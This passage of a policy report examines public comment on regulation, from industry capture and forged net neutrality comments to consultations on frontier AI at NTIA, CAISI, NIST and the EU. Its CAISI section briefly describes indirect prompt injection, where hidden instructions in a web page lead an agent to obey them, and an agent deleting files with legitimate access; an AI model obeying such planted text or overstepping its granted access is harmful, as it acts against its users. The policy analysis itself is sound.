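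The small number of major changes in Golden's study fits both accounts. Earlier drafts could help separate them by showing whether officials fixed weak points because they expected criticism. Wagner and colleagues had no such drafts and could measure only what happened after the notice, but they thought agencies had probably settled the basic questions by then. Both accounts can be true, since the prospect of a lawsuit may lead an agency to improve its evidence without making it more willing to reconsider its aim.

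An agency can get comments earlier by publishing questions before it chooses a policy. Only 11.4 per cent of the FCC's initial notices between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a specific proposal. In the others, the commission asked the public to help define the problem and suggest solutions. On important rules it often settled some issues first and sought more comments on the rest. Wagner and colleagues see promise in this approach, though others have criticised the FCC for it and suggested that it simply lacked the staff to write detailed proposals.

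CAISI could do the same with a test method by asking which attacks to include before it commits to a draft. That would address the timing problem. But the defenders' argument also depends on the threat of a lawsuit, which a voluntary consultation would probably not carry.

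## Dominance by interested parties and manufactured comments

Capture occurs when a public process comes to serve the parties it should be checking. Its oldest form works through personal rewards. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, a US agency that oversaw offshore drilling, where oil companies gave officials gifts and offered them future jobs. Better public comments are unlikely to influence officials in that position.

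Capture can also happen without bribes. If regulated companies hold most of the information an agency needs, and few other people understand the subject, honest officials may come to share the companies' view of it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted that the risk of capture would be highest where a policy puts heavy costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits across the public. Regulation of frontier AI fits that description well.

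People who say that industry has captured a comment process may mean any of four things. Industry may send most of the comments, which anyone can check by counting. It may get more of the changes it asks for than other commenters do, which requires comparing the proposed and final rules. It may have shaped the proposal before the public saw it, which only records of earlier meetings and letters can show. Or somebody may have forged public support, which an investigator has to check by finding and asking the supposed senders. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, a trade association could send 80 per cent of the comments on a rule and get none of the changes it asked for.

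### Who comments and whose requests succeed

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) provides the best-known evidence of unequal influence. It analysed almost 1,700 comments sent between 1994 and 2001 on little-noticed rules from four agencies. Businesses sent 57 per cent of the comments, and public interest groups about 6 per cent. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence was greater on rules where they made up a larger share of the commenters.

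Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. Each covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Industry commented on every rule and sent 81 per cent of the comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half the rules. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement.

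Industry submitted 81 per cent of the comments, so if the EPA had treated both sides' requests in the same way, the changes would have split in roughly that proportion. The study is therefore good evidence that industry made most of the requests, but weaker evidence that the EPA favoured industry when it responded.

Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But weakening changes also rose with the number of public interest comments, and environmental groups presumably did not want weaker rules. The more likely explanation is that contentious rules attract more comments from everyone and also change more.

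The coding was rough. The EPA's summaries generally didn't name the companies behind a request, so the researchers assumed every weakening change came from industry and every strengthening one from public interest groups. They couldn't reliably tell big changes from small ones. The students who coded the changes often disagreed, and their reliability score on the changes won by public interest groups was 0.36, against a benchmark of 0.75.

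### Contacts before the public stage

The study found a more striking imbalance in the period before the EPA published its proposals. The agency logged an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, compared with nine for state regulators and 0.7 for public interest groups. Those averages give a ratio of 120 to one between industry and public interest groups, although Wagner, Barnes and Peters put it at 170 to one or more. The EPA had no duty to log these contacts, so the true numbers may be higher.

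Another 86 written exchanges per rule followed formal requests from the EPA. The law told the agency to base its limits on the cleanest plants in each industry, which it could hardly do without asking the plants how they worked. One official told the law professor Cary Coglianese that the alternative was to consult textbooks and write "rules that are ridiculous". A corporate official told Coglianese that a company had spent nine months writing its own 300-page draft regulation, full of technical data, and had given it to the EPA before the agency had really started. The official said the draft had "a tremendous impact".

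That document probably taught the EPA something about how such plants run. It also gave the agency a starting point that the company had chosen, at a stage when almost nobody was there to dispute it.

Private lobbying can also stop a proposal from appearing. Yackee (2012) argues that interest groups sometimes use early *ex parte* lobbying, meaning private contact with officials, to keep an issue off an agency's agenda. When they succeed, there is no proposal and there are no comments, so studies that compare proposed rules with final ones will miss this influence.

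Interested parties can also lobby the White House budget office when it reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed this way. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. Businesses may have chosen to lobby on rules where they expected to win, so the pattern doesn't prove that their lobbying caused the changes.

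AI developers already work with CAISI under private agreements, and the White House has given some companies previews of its unpublished framework. Industry therefore already has influence over the process without a public channel. The main risk related to industry influence is that officials would open a public channel after settling the important questions with developers.

### Better information or unfair influence

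Businesses may win more changes because they know more about what the agency is regulating. Industry lawyers quoted by Wagner, Barnes and Peters say the EPA listens most to technical arguments, which are also the ones that can make it lose in court. Libgober and Rashin, as summarised by Fan and Yao, hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most only supplied information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Cuéllar found that sophisticated comments fared differently from other comments, regardless of who sent them, which also suggests that content matters.

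The two sides also tend to ask for different things. A company that has already spent months talking to the EPA may only want a deadline or a measurement adjusted. An environmental group seeing the proposal for the first time may object to the whole approach, and if the EPA agreed, it might have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. An agency that accepted small technical requests and refused large ones would therefore favour business, even if it ignored who had signed each comment.

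Other studies' findings are more mixed than Yackee and Yackee's. Golden's 1998 study found that when agencies did change a rule, they tended to side with commenters who supported the proposal over its critics. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found that coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, an advantage that has little to do with better information. Those members disproportionately side with private interests.

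Fan and Yao found no clear sign that the EPA was treating comments as votes. It revised 62 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68 per cent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Their comparison of organisations with individuals is harder to interpret. Organisations sent most of the comments on about 13 of the 15 heavily discussed obligations where the EPA changed only the wording, but on only 57 of the 100 where it changed what companies had to do. One would expect the opposite pattern if organisations were winning the important changes.

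However, Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and an organisation may be a charity rather than a company. They found no clear difference within a single rulemaking. They conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because only some groups can find and contest an obligation buried in a 200-page proposal.

To tell whether an agency was captured or persuaded by good information, researchers would have to compare requests of similar quality from different senders and check whether the claims the agency accepted were true. If a company said a pollution limit would cost it $50 million, researchers could look up what it later spent. Yackee and Yackee's results, like those of Wagner, Barnes and Peters, show which way rules changed, but not whether accurate information supported the changes.

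Accurate information can still mislead an agency if it all comes from one side. Suppose a test of AI models contains 20 errors, ten that make models look too dangerous and ten that make them look too safe. On average, these errors roughly cancel out. Developers have an incentive to report only the first ten. Their reports are correct, but once the agency fixes those errors, the test makes every model look safer than it is. An outsider who found some of the other ten errors would help the agency more than another careful submission from a developer.

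### The fake net neutrality comments of 2017

The FCC received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal the net neutrality rules. After an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

About 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC came from a campaign for the repeal of net neutrality rules. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for the campaign, or about 49 cents per comment. The money went to six lead generators, companies that normally collect consumers' details for marketers. They were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards in return for comments, but instead they made up the comments and attached the names of real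 consumers without their consent.

The attorney general's office called this a "secret campaign" to pass off industry-directed comments as unpaid public support, but it did not find that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), the companies had therefore not broken New York law. Three of the six lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. This was slightly more than the coalition had spent on all six.

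The other 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *NY AG Letitia James Says FCC Got 22 Million Comments* reports that a 19-year-old college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them, using automated software and invented identities. The student had no client or budget, yet produced nearly as many comments as an industry coalition did with $4.2 million.

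The FCC went ahead with the repeal, but the fake comments may not have influenced its decision. The case proves that support was forged on both sides. Evidence that the broadband industry captured the FCC would have to come from elsewhere, such as the industry's private contacts with the commissioners.

In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, written the same month as the attorney general's report, Farrell and Schneier pointed out that investigators had caught the fraud because it was fairly crude. They warned that AI would soon be able to write millions of comments that looked genuine.

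### Machine-written comments in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented recent dispute, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered clean air rules in June 2025 that would phase out gas-powered appliances in Southern California. More than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a company in Washington that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The comments could have decided such a close vote, but no board member is known to have switched because of them.

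It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the comments. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools that personalise messages (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). The more serious allegation is that some of the supposed senders never agreed to take part. Of five who answered an inquiry, three said they knew nothing about the comments in their names. The company denies sending any email without consent. Almost everyone else who received the inquiry ignored it, so those answers can't show how many of the 20,000 comments were false.

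Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received similar emails from a campaign run through another company, Speak4, and ten people listed as senders said they hadn't sent any. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the clean air rules and sent the officials' letter, so its description of the comments as AI-generated comes from one side of the dispute.

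Some automated comments express a real person's opinion. Planning Magazine describes a British service that takes one citizen's objection to housing projects and submits it on every project under review. Planning offices may then receive hundreds of copies from someone who has read none of the plans.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sometimes gets tens of thousands of comments on a proposal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Tax Regulations* (2026) warns that they could overwhelm IRS officials. Members of the public told GAO that they used AI to help write comments. Because AI can word the same point differently for each person, near-duplicates have become harder to identify. Grouping software, which made older letter-writing campaigns easy to process, is therefore less effective.

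AI cannot be the only cause of the growth in comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that Regulations.gov published about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year over the following decade. Much of that decade had passed before chatbots became widely available. Most of the comments are on a small but growing number of proposals that draw huge responses.

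### What agencies can detect

Software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable on single documents. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrasing or translating a text can defeat it, and that it wrongly flags some groups of writers more than others. CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments* reports that a 2023 tax rule drew 44,000 comments. On a proposal with that many comments, a detector that mislabels 5 per cent of human writing could wrongly flag up to 2,200 of them as AI-written.

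Estimating the share of AI text in a large collection is more realistic. The same paper describes a study of reviews written for AI conferences, which estimated that language models had substantially altered 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the text. An agency could use this method to estimate how much of a docket was machine-written, but not to decide which comments to discard.

The main problem is comments filed in people's names without their consent, which even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss. The lead generators of 2017 committed this kind of identity fraud without modern AI. A detector would also flag an engineer who asked a chatbot to tidy up a sound objection, though the engineer did nothing wrong. To find forged support, an agency has to contact the people named and ask whether they sent the comments. That is slow, and the Southern California inquiry shows how few may reply.

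The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, accepts that agencies will receive some false comments. In its 2021 *Adoption of Recommendations*, it advised agencies to use software that groups duplicates and to let people have comments that others sent in their names removed or made anonymous. In October 2026 it asked the public how agencies should process comments, so the advice may change.

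Not every agency has followed such advice. GAO found that the IRS had no policy on mass comments or on comments written with AI. The IRS is considering an AI tool to analyse comments, and its lawyers are checking whether relying on it would satisfy the agency's duty to review them.

### Forging a count and burying a fact

Until September 2026, a person could inflate the number of comments on a federal proposal without writing any fake ones. Regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented, and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land management proposal. The count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September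 but left the old totals in place.

This loophole probably explains why news outlets reported half a million comments on a 2026 proposal about federal grants. McKenzie (2026) reported 496,769, but the White House budget office, which made the proposal, has posted 164,654. A maintenance order for one Airbus Canada aircraft shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Such gaps can also occur without inflated counts, because the EPA often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. For most proposals in a random sample of 300, the numbers of comments received and posted were close.

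Organised campaigns are not always forged. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 of the comments on the grants proposal and found that 94 per cent opposed it. Nearly nine in ten of the supportive comments used the same form letter. Those 2,500 or so supporters may all be real people, but together they gave the budget office one argument to consider.

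A count of comments is evidence of public opinion only if each comment comes from a different real person who agrees with it, and an agency can't verify this by reading the comments. A technical claim that the agency can test, such as a report of prompts that make a model write attack code, is harder to fake. Someone could invent the report or edit a transcript, but the agency could not reproduce the behavior unless the model really had the fault.

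The check takes time, though, and AI has made it easy to write enough false reports to use up all the time an agency has. Suppose ten true reports about a model arrive among 10,000 false ones, and each describes a different fault, so grouping duplicates doesn't help. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. If officials had 100 hours and picked reports at random, they would have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing even one true report.

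Interested parties were overwhelming agencies with information long before AI. In a 1978 book quoted by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam wrote that a company forced to disclose a damaging fact could bury it "in a mountain of irrelevant material". An AI developer could do this with entirely accurate documents. An agency that asked about one failed safety test might receive 4,000 pages of test logs, with the failure buried in them, two days before its deadline.

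### Whether competitors gamed the patent pilots

Many patent professionals expected companies to misuse Britain's Peer-to-Patent pilot by raising objections to competitors' applications. The UK Intellectual Property Office saw no evidence that this happened. It also doubted that the tactic would bring an unfair advantage, because the office should refuse patents for inventions that are not new, and irrelevant documents were unlikely to fool an examiner into refusing one for a new invention.

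The office admitted that it had too few cases to draw conclusions, since only 11 of the 172 applications received a response. If 24 per cent of all such responses were attempts at gaming, a sample of 11 would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing none. The pilot can therefore rule out a very high rate of gaming, but not a rate of one in five or one in ten.

It might not have spotted gaming either. Examiners rated five of the 11 responses unhelpful, and a competitor could have sent any of them. Registrants had to give very little information about themselves, and the examiners' survey was about how useful the documents were. The American evidence has a similar weakness. Only three active reviewers there described their interest as competitive, but someone trying to obstruct a rival would have had good reason to choose another answer.

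In the British pilot, competitors also had little to gain from obstruction. The office examined each application on its usual schedule, so many weak objections would not have delayed a rival's patent. Applicants might have tried to avoid public comment by requesting faster examination. Two applications received such requests during the pilot, and the office kept both in it. Nobody flooded the website, so the office gained no experience of handling thousands of submissions against a deadline.

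## Public consultations on AI rules and standards

Since 2024, governments have repeatedly sought public comment on frontier AI, usually on general policy or how to test models. The main US federal consultations were not formal rulemakings, so the agencies had no clear legal duty to answer objections. Several also began with open questions instead of a draft, which makes it hard to tell whether a comment changed anything.

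### Open-weight models and the AI Action Plan

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, gave the public 30 days to comment on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. President Biden's 2023 executive order required NTIA to consult the public and write a report. NTIA asked about the models' risks and benefits and how the government should respond. According to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models*, it also asked how foreign adversaries might use the models and how much this would add to the risks from closed models.

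NTIA counted 332 written comments, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. Some contributors supplied facts that officials could check. For example, Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, described how open models had lagged behind the most advanced ones, and argued that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. Others mainly took a position, such as the Center for Data Innovation (2024), which urged officials not to restrict open models and cited earlier disputes over encryption.

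NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended that the government monitor their risks. The Center for Data Innovation got the result it wanted, but that doesn't show its comment made a difference. NTIA also held many meetings with interested parties. Its head, Alan Davidson, was already saying during the consultation that officials should compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and of information that was already easy to find. NTIA had published no draft, so nobody can check whether the comments changed its position.

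The Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan drew far more responses. From 6 February to 15 March 2025, the administration asked which policies would sustain and enhance America's "AI dominance", according to the comments page of NITRD, the federal research office that collected the responses. NITRD published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The White House (2025) described the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

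For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to classify all of them by type of sender and attitude to AI. Technology companies generally wanted light regulation. The leading AI developers and internet platforms tended to favour speed and deregulation, though Anthropic stressed safety. Civil society groups put more weight on trust, accountability and protection from harm.

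The classification is cruder than those labels suggest. "Civil society" included individuals, universities and state governments, but also large companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo, and every trade association, including those that lobby for AI companies. Carvão and colleagues compared two language models and found that they agreed on about 99 per cent of sender types and 85 per cent of attitudes, but two models can make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues also called the responses a representative snapshot of American opinion, but the responses can't be representative because the respondents chose to take part.

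The software discarded 485 responses, just under 5 per cent, for lacking meaningful policy input, including one that only asked for data centres in Utah. The rest apparently contained some policy suggestion, but that is weak evidence that they were useful.

The final plan appeared in July 2025. *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the plan's priorities with the comments. This comparison can show where the plan agreed with the comments, but not whether the comments influenced it. The White House had said from the start that it wanted to avoid unnecessarily burdensome rules, so the plan would probably have pleased the technology companies even if none of them had commented. As with NTIA, there was no draft to compare with the final version.

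### What CAISI heard about AI agents

CAISI asked more technical questions in January 2026 through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request concerned AI systems that can act on their own, for instance by sending messages or changing files. CAISI asked what threats these agents face, how to assess their security, and how to limit and monitor what they can do.

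More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted just over 80 substantive comments, about 9 per cent of the total. They don't explain what made a comment substantive, so the count is only a rough guide to how much officials had to sort through. About three-quarters of the 70 or so organisations they list are companies or trade associations. Only four or five are university groups, though they chose filings that interested them and may have missed others.

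In their comments, many companies named indirect prompt injection as the main threat. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Several comments called for an additional safeguard outside the model, including those from the AI company Perplexity and the *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. For example, a separate program could block any payment above a set amount, whatever the model decides.

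Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an AI agent causes harm using access it was legitimately given. For example, an agent that a company lets manage its files might delete the wrong ones without anyone having broken in. Both companies have an interest in how the government treats such incidents, but an official can confirm the gap by reading the definitions.

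Other suggestions came closer to marketing. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wanted agents to have their own identities, and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Wallsten and Lam think the market is too fragmented for one company to control the outcome, but they warn that whichever design NIST chooses could become a barrier to competitors. Even a voluntary standard can end up in government contracts, insurance policies and negligence cases. They found only one filer, the app developers' association ACT, that directly raised the danger of shutting out small companies.

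CAISI reported on the comments in May 2026, about two months after the deadline. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting. Commenters also wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. This was a quick and useful reply for a small agency, but it summarised the comments without deciding which were right. The comments' effect will be easier to judge when CAISI publishes guidance on agents, because readers can then check whether it includes the outside safeguard or the revised definition of an incident.

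The rules for submitting comments probably affected what CAISI received. NIST (2026) told contributors that it would post all relevant comments online "without change or redaction", so anyone can check the summary against the originals. But a security researcher who had found a working attack on a popular agent would have had good reason to leave out the details.

### Who takes part

Many of the same organisations respond to each consultation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all commented on the AI Action Plan, according to Just Security, and all four later answered CAISI's questions about agents. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, commented on open-weight models, the Action Plan and NIST's guidance on misuse. These organisations have staff whose job includes writing such comments. They may provide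 good evidence, but officials already know how to reach them.

*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of calls for comment on AI in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied widely with how each government sought input and with local concerns. In Australia, individuals sent 161 submissions (36 per cent), companies sent 106, and charities and other non-profits sent 65. The study's main criticism is that policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns. This is a more serious problem for a consultation meant to find out what the public wants than for one meant to find errors in a test.

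### Tracing suggestions through NIST's drafts

NIST has published several drafts on managing and testing AI risks, so readers can look for changes across them. The longest-running is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), voluntary guidance for developers on preventing people from using powerful models to cause serious harm. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024, later updated) reports that more than 70 experts sent feedback on the first draft.

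The second draft came out in January 2025. The official notice, reproduced in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), attributes some of the changes to public comments. It also lists two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, but does not state whether anyone suggested them.

Two commenters said that NIST had followed their advice. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) said that several changes matched the center's earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines across a model's life. Timelines matter because a developer that assesses a model's risks only just before launch has little time to fix what it finds.

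This is the most specific match between a suggestion and a text in any of these consultations, but it is weak evidence of influence. The match was reported by the commenter, which had reason to claim success. Other people may have asked for the same change, or NIST may have planned it anyway. The change also appeared in another draft, and no specific technical suggestion in any of the cases can be traced from a submission into a final document.

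Replies to rejected suggestions would be just as informative. The trade association SIIA wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if there was not yet good technical guidance on how to carry it out. It also objected that the first draft treated different kinds of models alike. NIST did not reply to each point, so commenters have to compare the drafts and guess whether officials disagreed, ran out of time or overlooked the comment.

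In early 2026, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on how to make automated tests of language models valid and reproducible. A coalition of civil rights and other civil society groups welcomed the draft in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) but wanted NIST to expand it. From August to October, NIST (2026) asked for feedback on a broader evaluation framework, including from people who use test results to decide what to buy.

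The latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the extent to which an AI model helps people do something they would otherwise find harder, such as planning a cyberattack. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) NIST opened the draft for comment on 24 November and will accept comments until 22 February 2027. This 90-day period is three times as long as the government's early access to a model under Executive Order 14409.

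NIST's policy on publishing comments varies. It promised to post comments about agents, but said only that it "may release" those on the evaluation framework. For an earlier outline of a testing standard, NIST (2025) said that submissions would become part of the public record and that it might acknowledge significant contributions in the final text. Such acknowledgements would reward contributors and help readers trace how comments influenced the standard, especially if they listed what each contributor changed.

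CAISI also gets help with test methods from partners it has selected. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, which it had developed through a partnership with the centre. A partner can do months of work that no unpaid commenter would take on. Public comment could still be useful afterwards, because other people are more likely than a test's builders to notice what it leaves out.

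### The dispute over the EU's code of practice

The European Union consulted outsiders more intensively than the American agencies did. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants gave feedback, including AI developers, other companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants could speak in working groups or send written comments within two weeks of each meeting, according to the Commission.

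The experts published successive drafts and revised each one. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the feedback was extremely helpful and led to substantial changes, and its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats this in almost the same words. The statement may well be true both times, but participants can't tell from it whose feedback led to which change.

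In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code. They based this on interviews and lobbying documents, according to Euronews (2025). One of the documents was a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" (Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*). The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. In June the two groups complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, and said the Commission had not responded to their concerns (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

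The Commission acknowledged that developers had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. It explained that developers were the code's "main addressees", since they would be the ones following it. This is a reasonable argument for consulting them, because a code that developers could not carry out would not protect anyone. The EPA had a similar reason to ask factories how they worked before it limited their pollution.

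But the argument doesn't justify every advantage the companies allegedly had. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* objects that leading US companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If so, the other participants could not respond to the newest wording or challenge what the companies said about it. The Commission could have consulted developers separately and still shown everyone the same draft and a record of what the developers requested.

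The code came out on 10 July 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, said developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He also said he and a colleague had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Meta refused to sign the code, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the final text an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act (European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

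The evidence for unequal access is strong because the Commission confirmed the separate workshops. The evidence that this access weakened the code is less direct. To show that it did, researchers would have to match the companies' requests with changes between drafts, then check whether other participants had asked for the same changes or whether the companies were right to ask for them.

### New York and California

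State laws may eventually provide better evidence. New York's RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). State law generally requires public comment on new rules, so a future proposal should leave a draft, comments and a final text to compare.

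California's SB 53 leaves less to comment on. It requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but, as California Assembly staff noted, doesn't prescribe particular standards. Officials still have to settle practical questions, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues list several, including how much detail developers should publish and how the state should sort reports of AI incidents. Neither law has yet led to a rulemaking with comments and a final rule to study.

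New York must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's law has a similar provision. These channels come closer to input on individual cases than any of the consultations, because a report can concern a single model. But they are designed for incidents that have already happened, so they may not suit a researcher who finds a dangerous weakness before anyone exploits it.

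### Commenting on a test and commenting on a model

The federal consultations and the EU code all produced input about rules. The questions covered policies, safeguards or test methods, and contributors could answer them without using any particular model.

Such comments can still be technically demanding. In the consultation on agents, Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work correctly between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, the tester needs about 300,000. A statistician could therefore show, without access to the agent, that a draft method calling for only 100 attempts was inadequate.

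The same is true of uplift tests. Suppose a draft recommended comparing people who use an AI model with people who have no help. A biologist could object that the second group should at least have a search engine, because otherwise the test would count information that anyone can find online as uplift from the model. That objection would apply to every model the agency tested.

Neither the statistician nor the biologist could say whether a particular model would pass. Someone has to run the test on the model or observe it in use to find out. Experience with earlier models can suggest where to look for weaknesses, but a new model may lack those weaknesses or have different ones. A contributor who wants to give CAISI evidence about an unreleased model therefore needs access to it, or information from someone who has access.

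## What outsiders can see of a frontier model, and what expert reviewers have found

Volunteers in Peer-to-Patent could read the whole application before they looked for evidence against it. Outsiders usually can't see an unreleased AI model, and may not know that it exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. The patent schemes are a good guide to AI review only if outsiders can get information about a model that serves the same purpose as the published application.

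| | Patent application | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Published object | The full application, usually after 18 months | Often nothing until launch |
| Stated claim | Numbered claims that define the invention | No required form |
| Legal test of relevance | Was the invention already known or obvious? | A classified threshold for cyber capability, and none for other harms |
| Time to respond | Usually at least six months | Up to 30 days under the executive order |
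| Harm from disclosure | Almost none, because the evidence is already public | A report of a flaw may help attackers |

A patent claim specifies exactly what volunteers have to disprove, but a developer's statement that its model is safe is too vague to do so. Anthropic's risk report comes closer, because it divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. An outsider could send evidence against that claim, but one example would rarely defeat it, whereas one earlier publication can defeat a patent claim.

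Contributors also need to know what officials consider relevant. Suppose a researcher finds that a model can combine several minor software flaws into a serious attack. This capability might be close to the government's threshold or far below it. Because the threshold is classified, the researcher could spend a week documenting something that officials regard as routine.

Most of these problems are smaller once a company releases a model, since outsiders can then test it themselves and send evidence over several months. But disclosing a flaw becomes more dangerous, because attackers can use it straight away.

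### The dispute over the White House framework

The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models by its 1 August 2026 deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that later in August, officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

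Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on 1 September. The administration had not disclosed what the framework contained, which companies were involved or what legal authority it relied on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

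A week later, news broke that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest developers and left everyone else uninformed.

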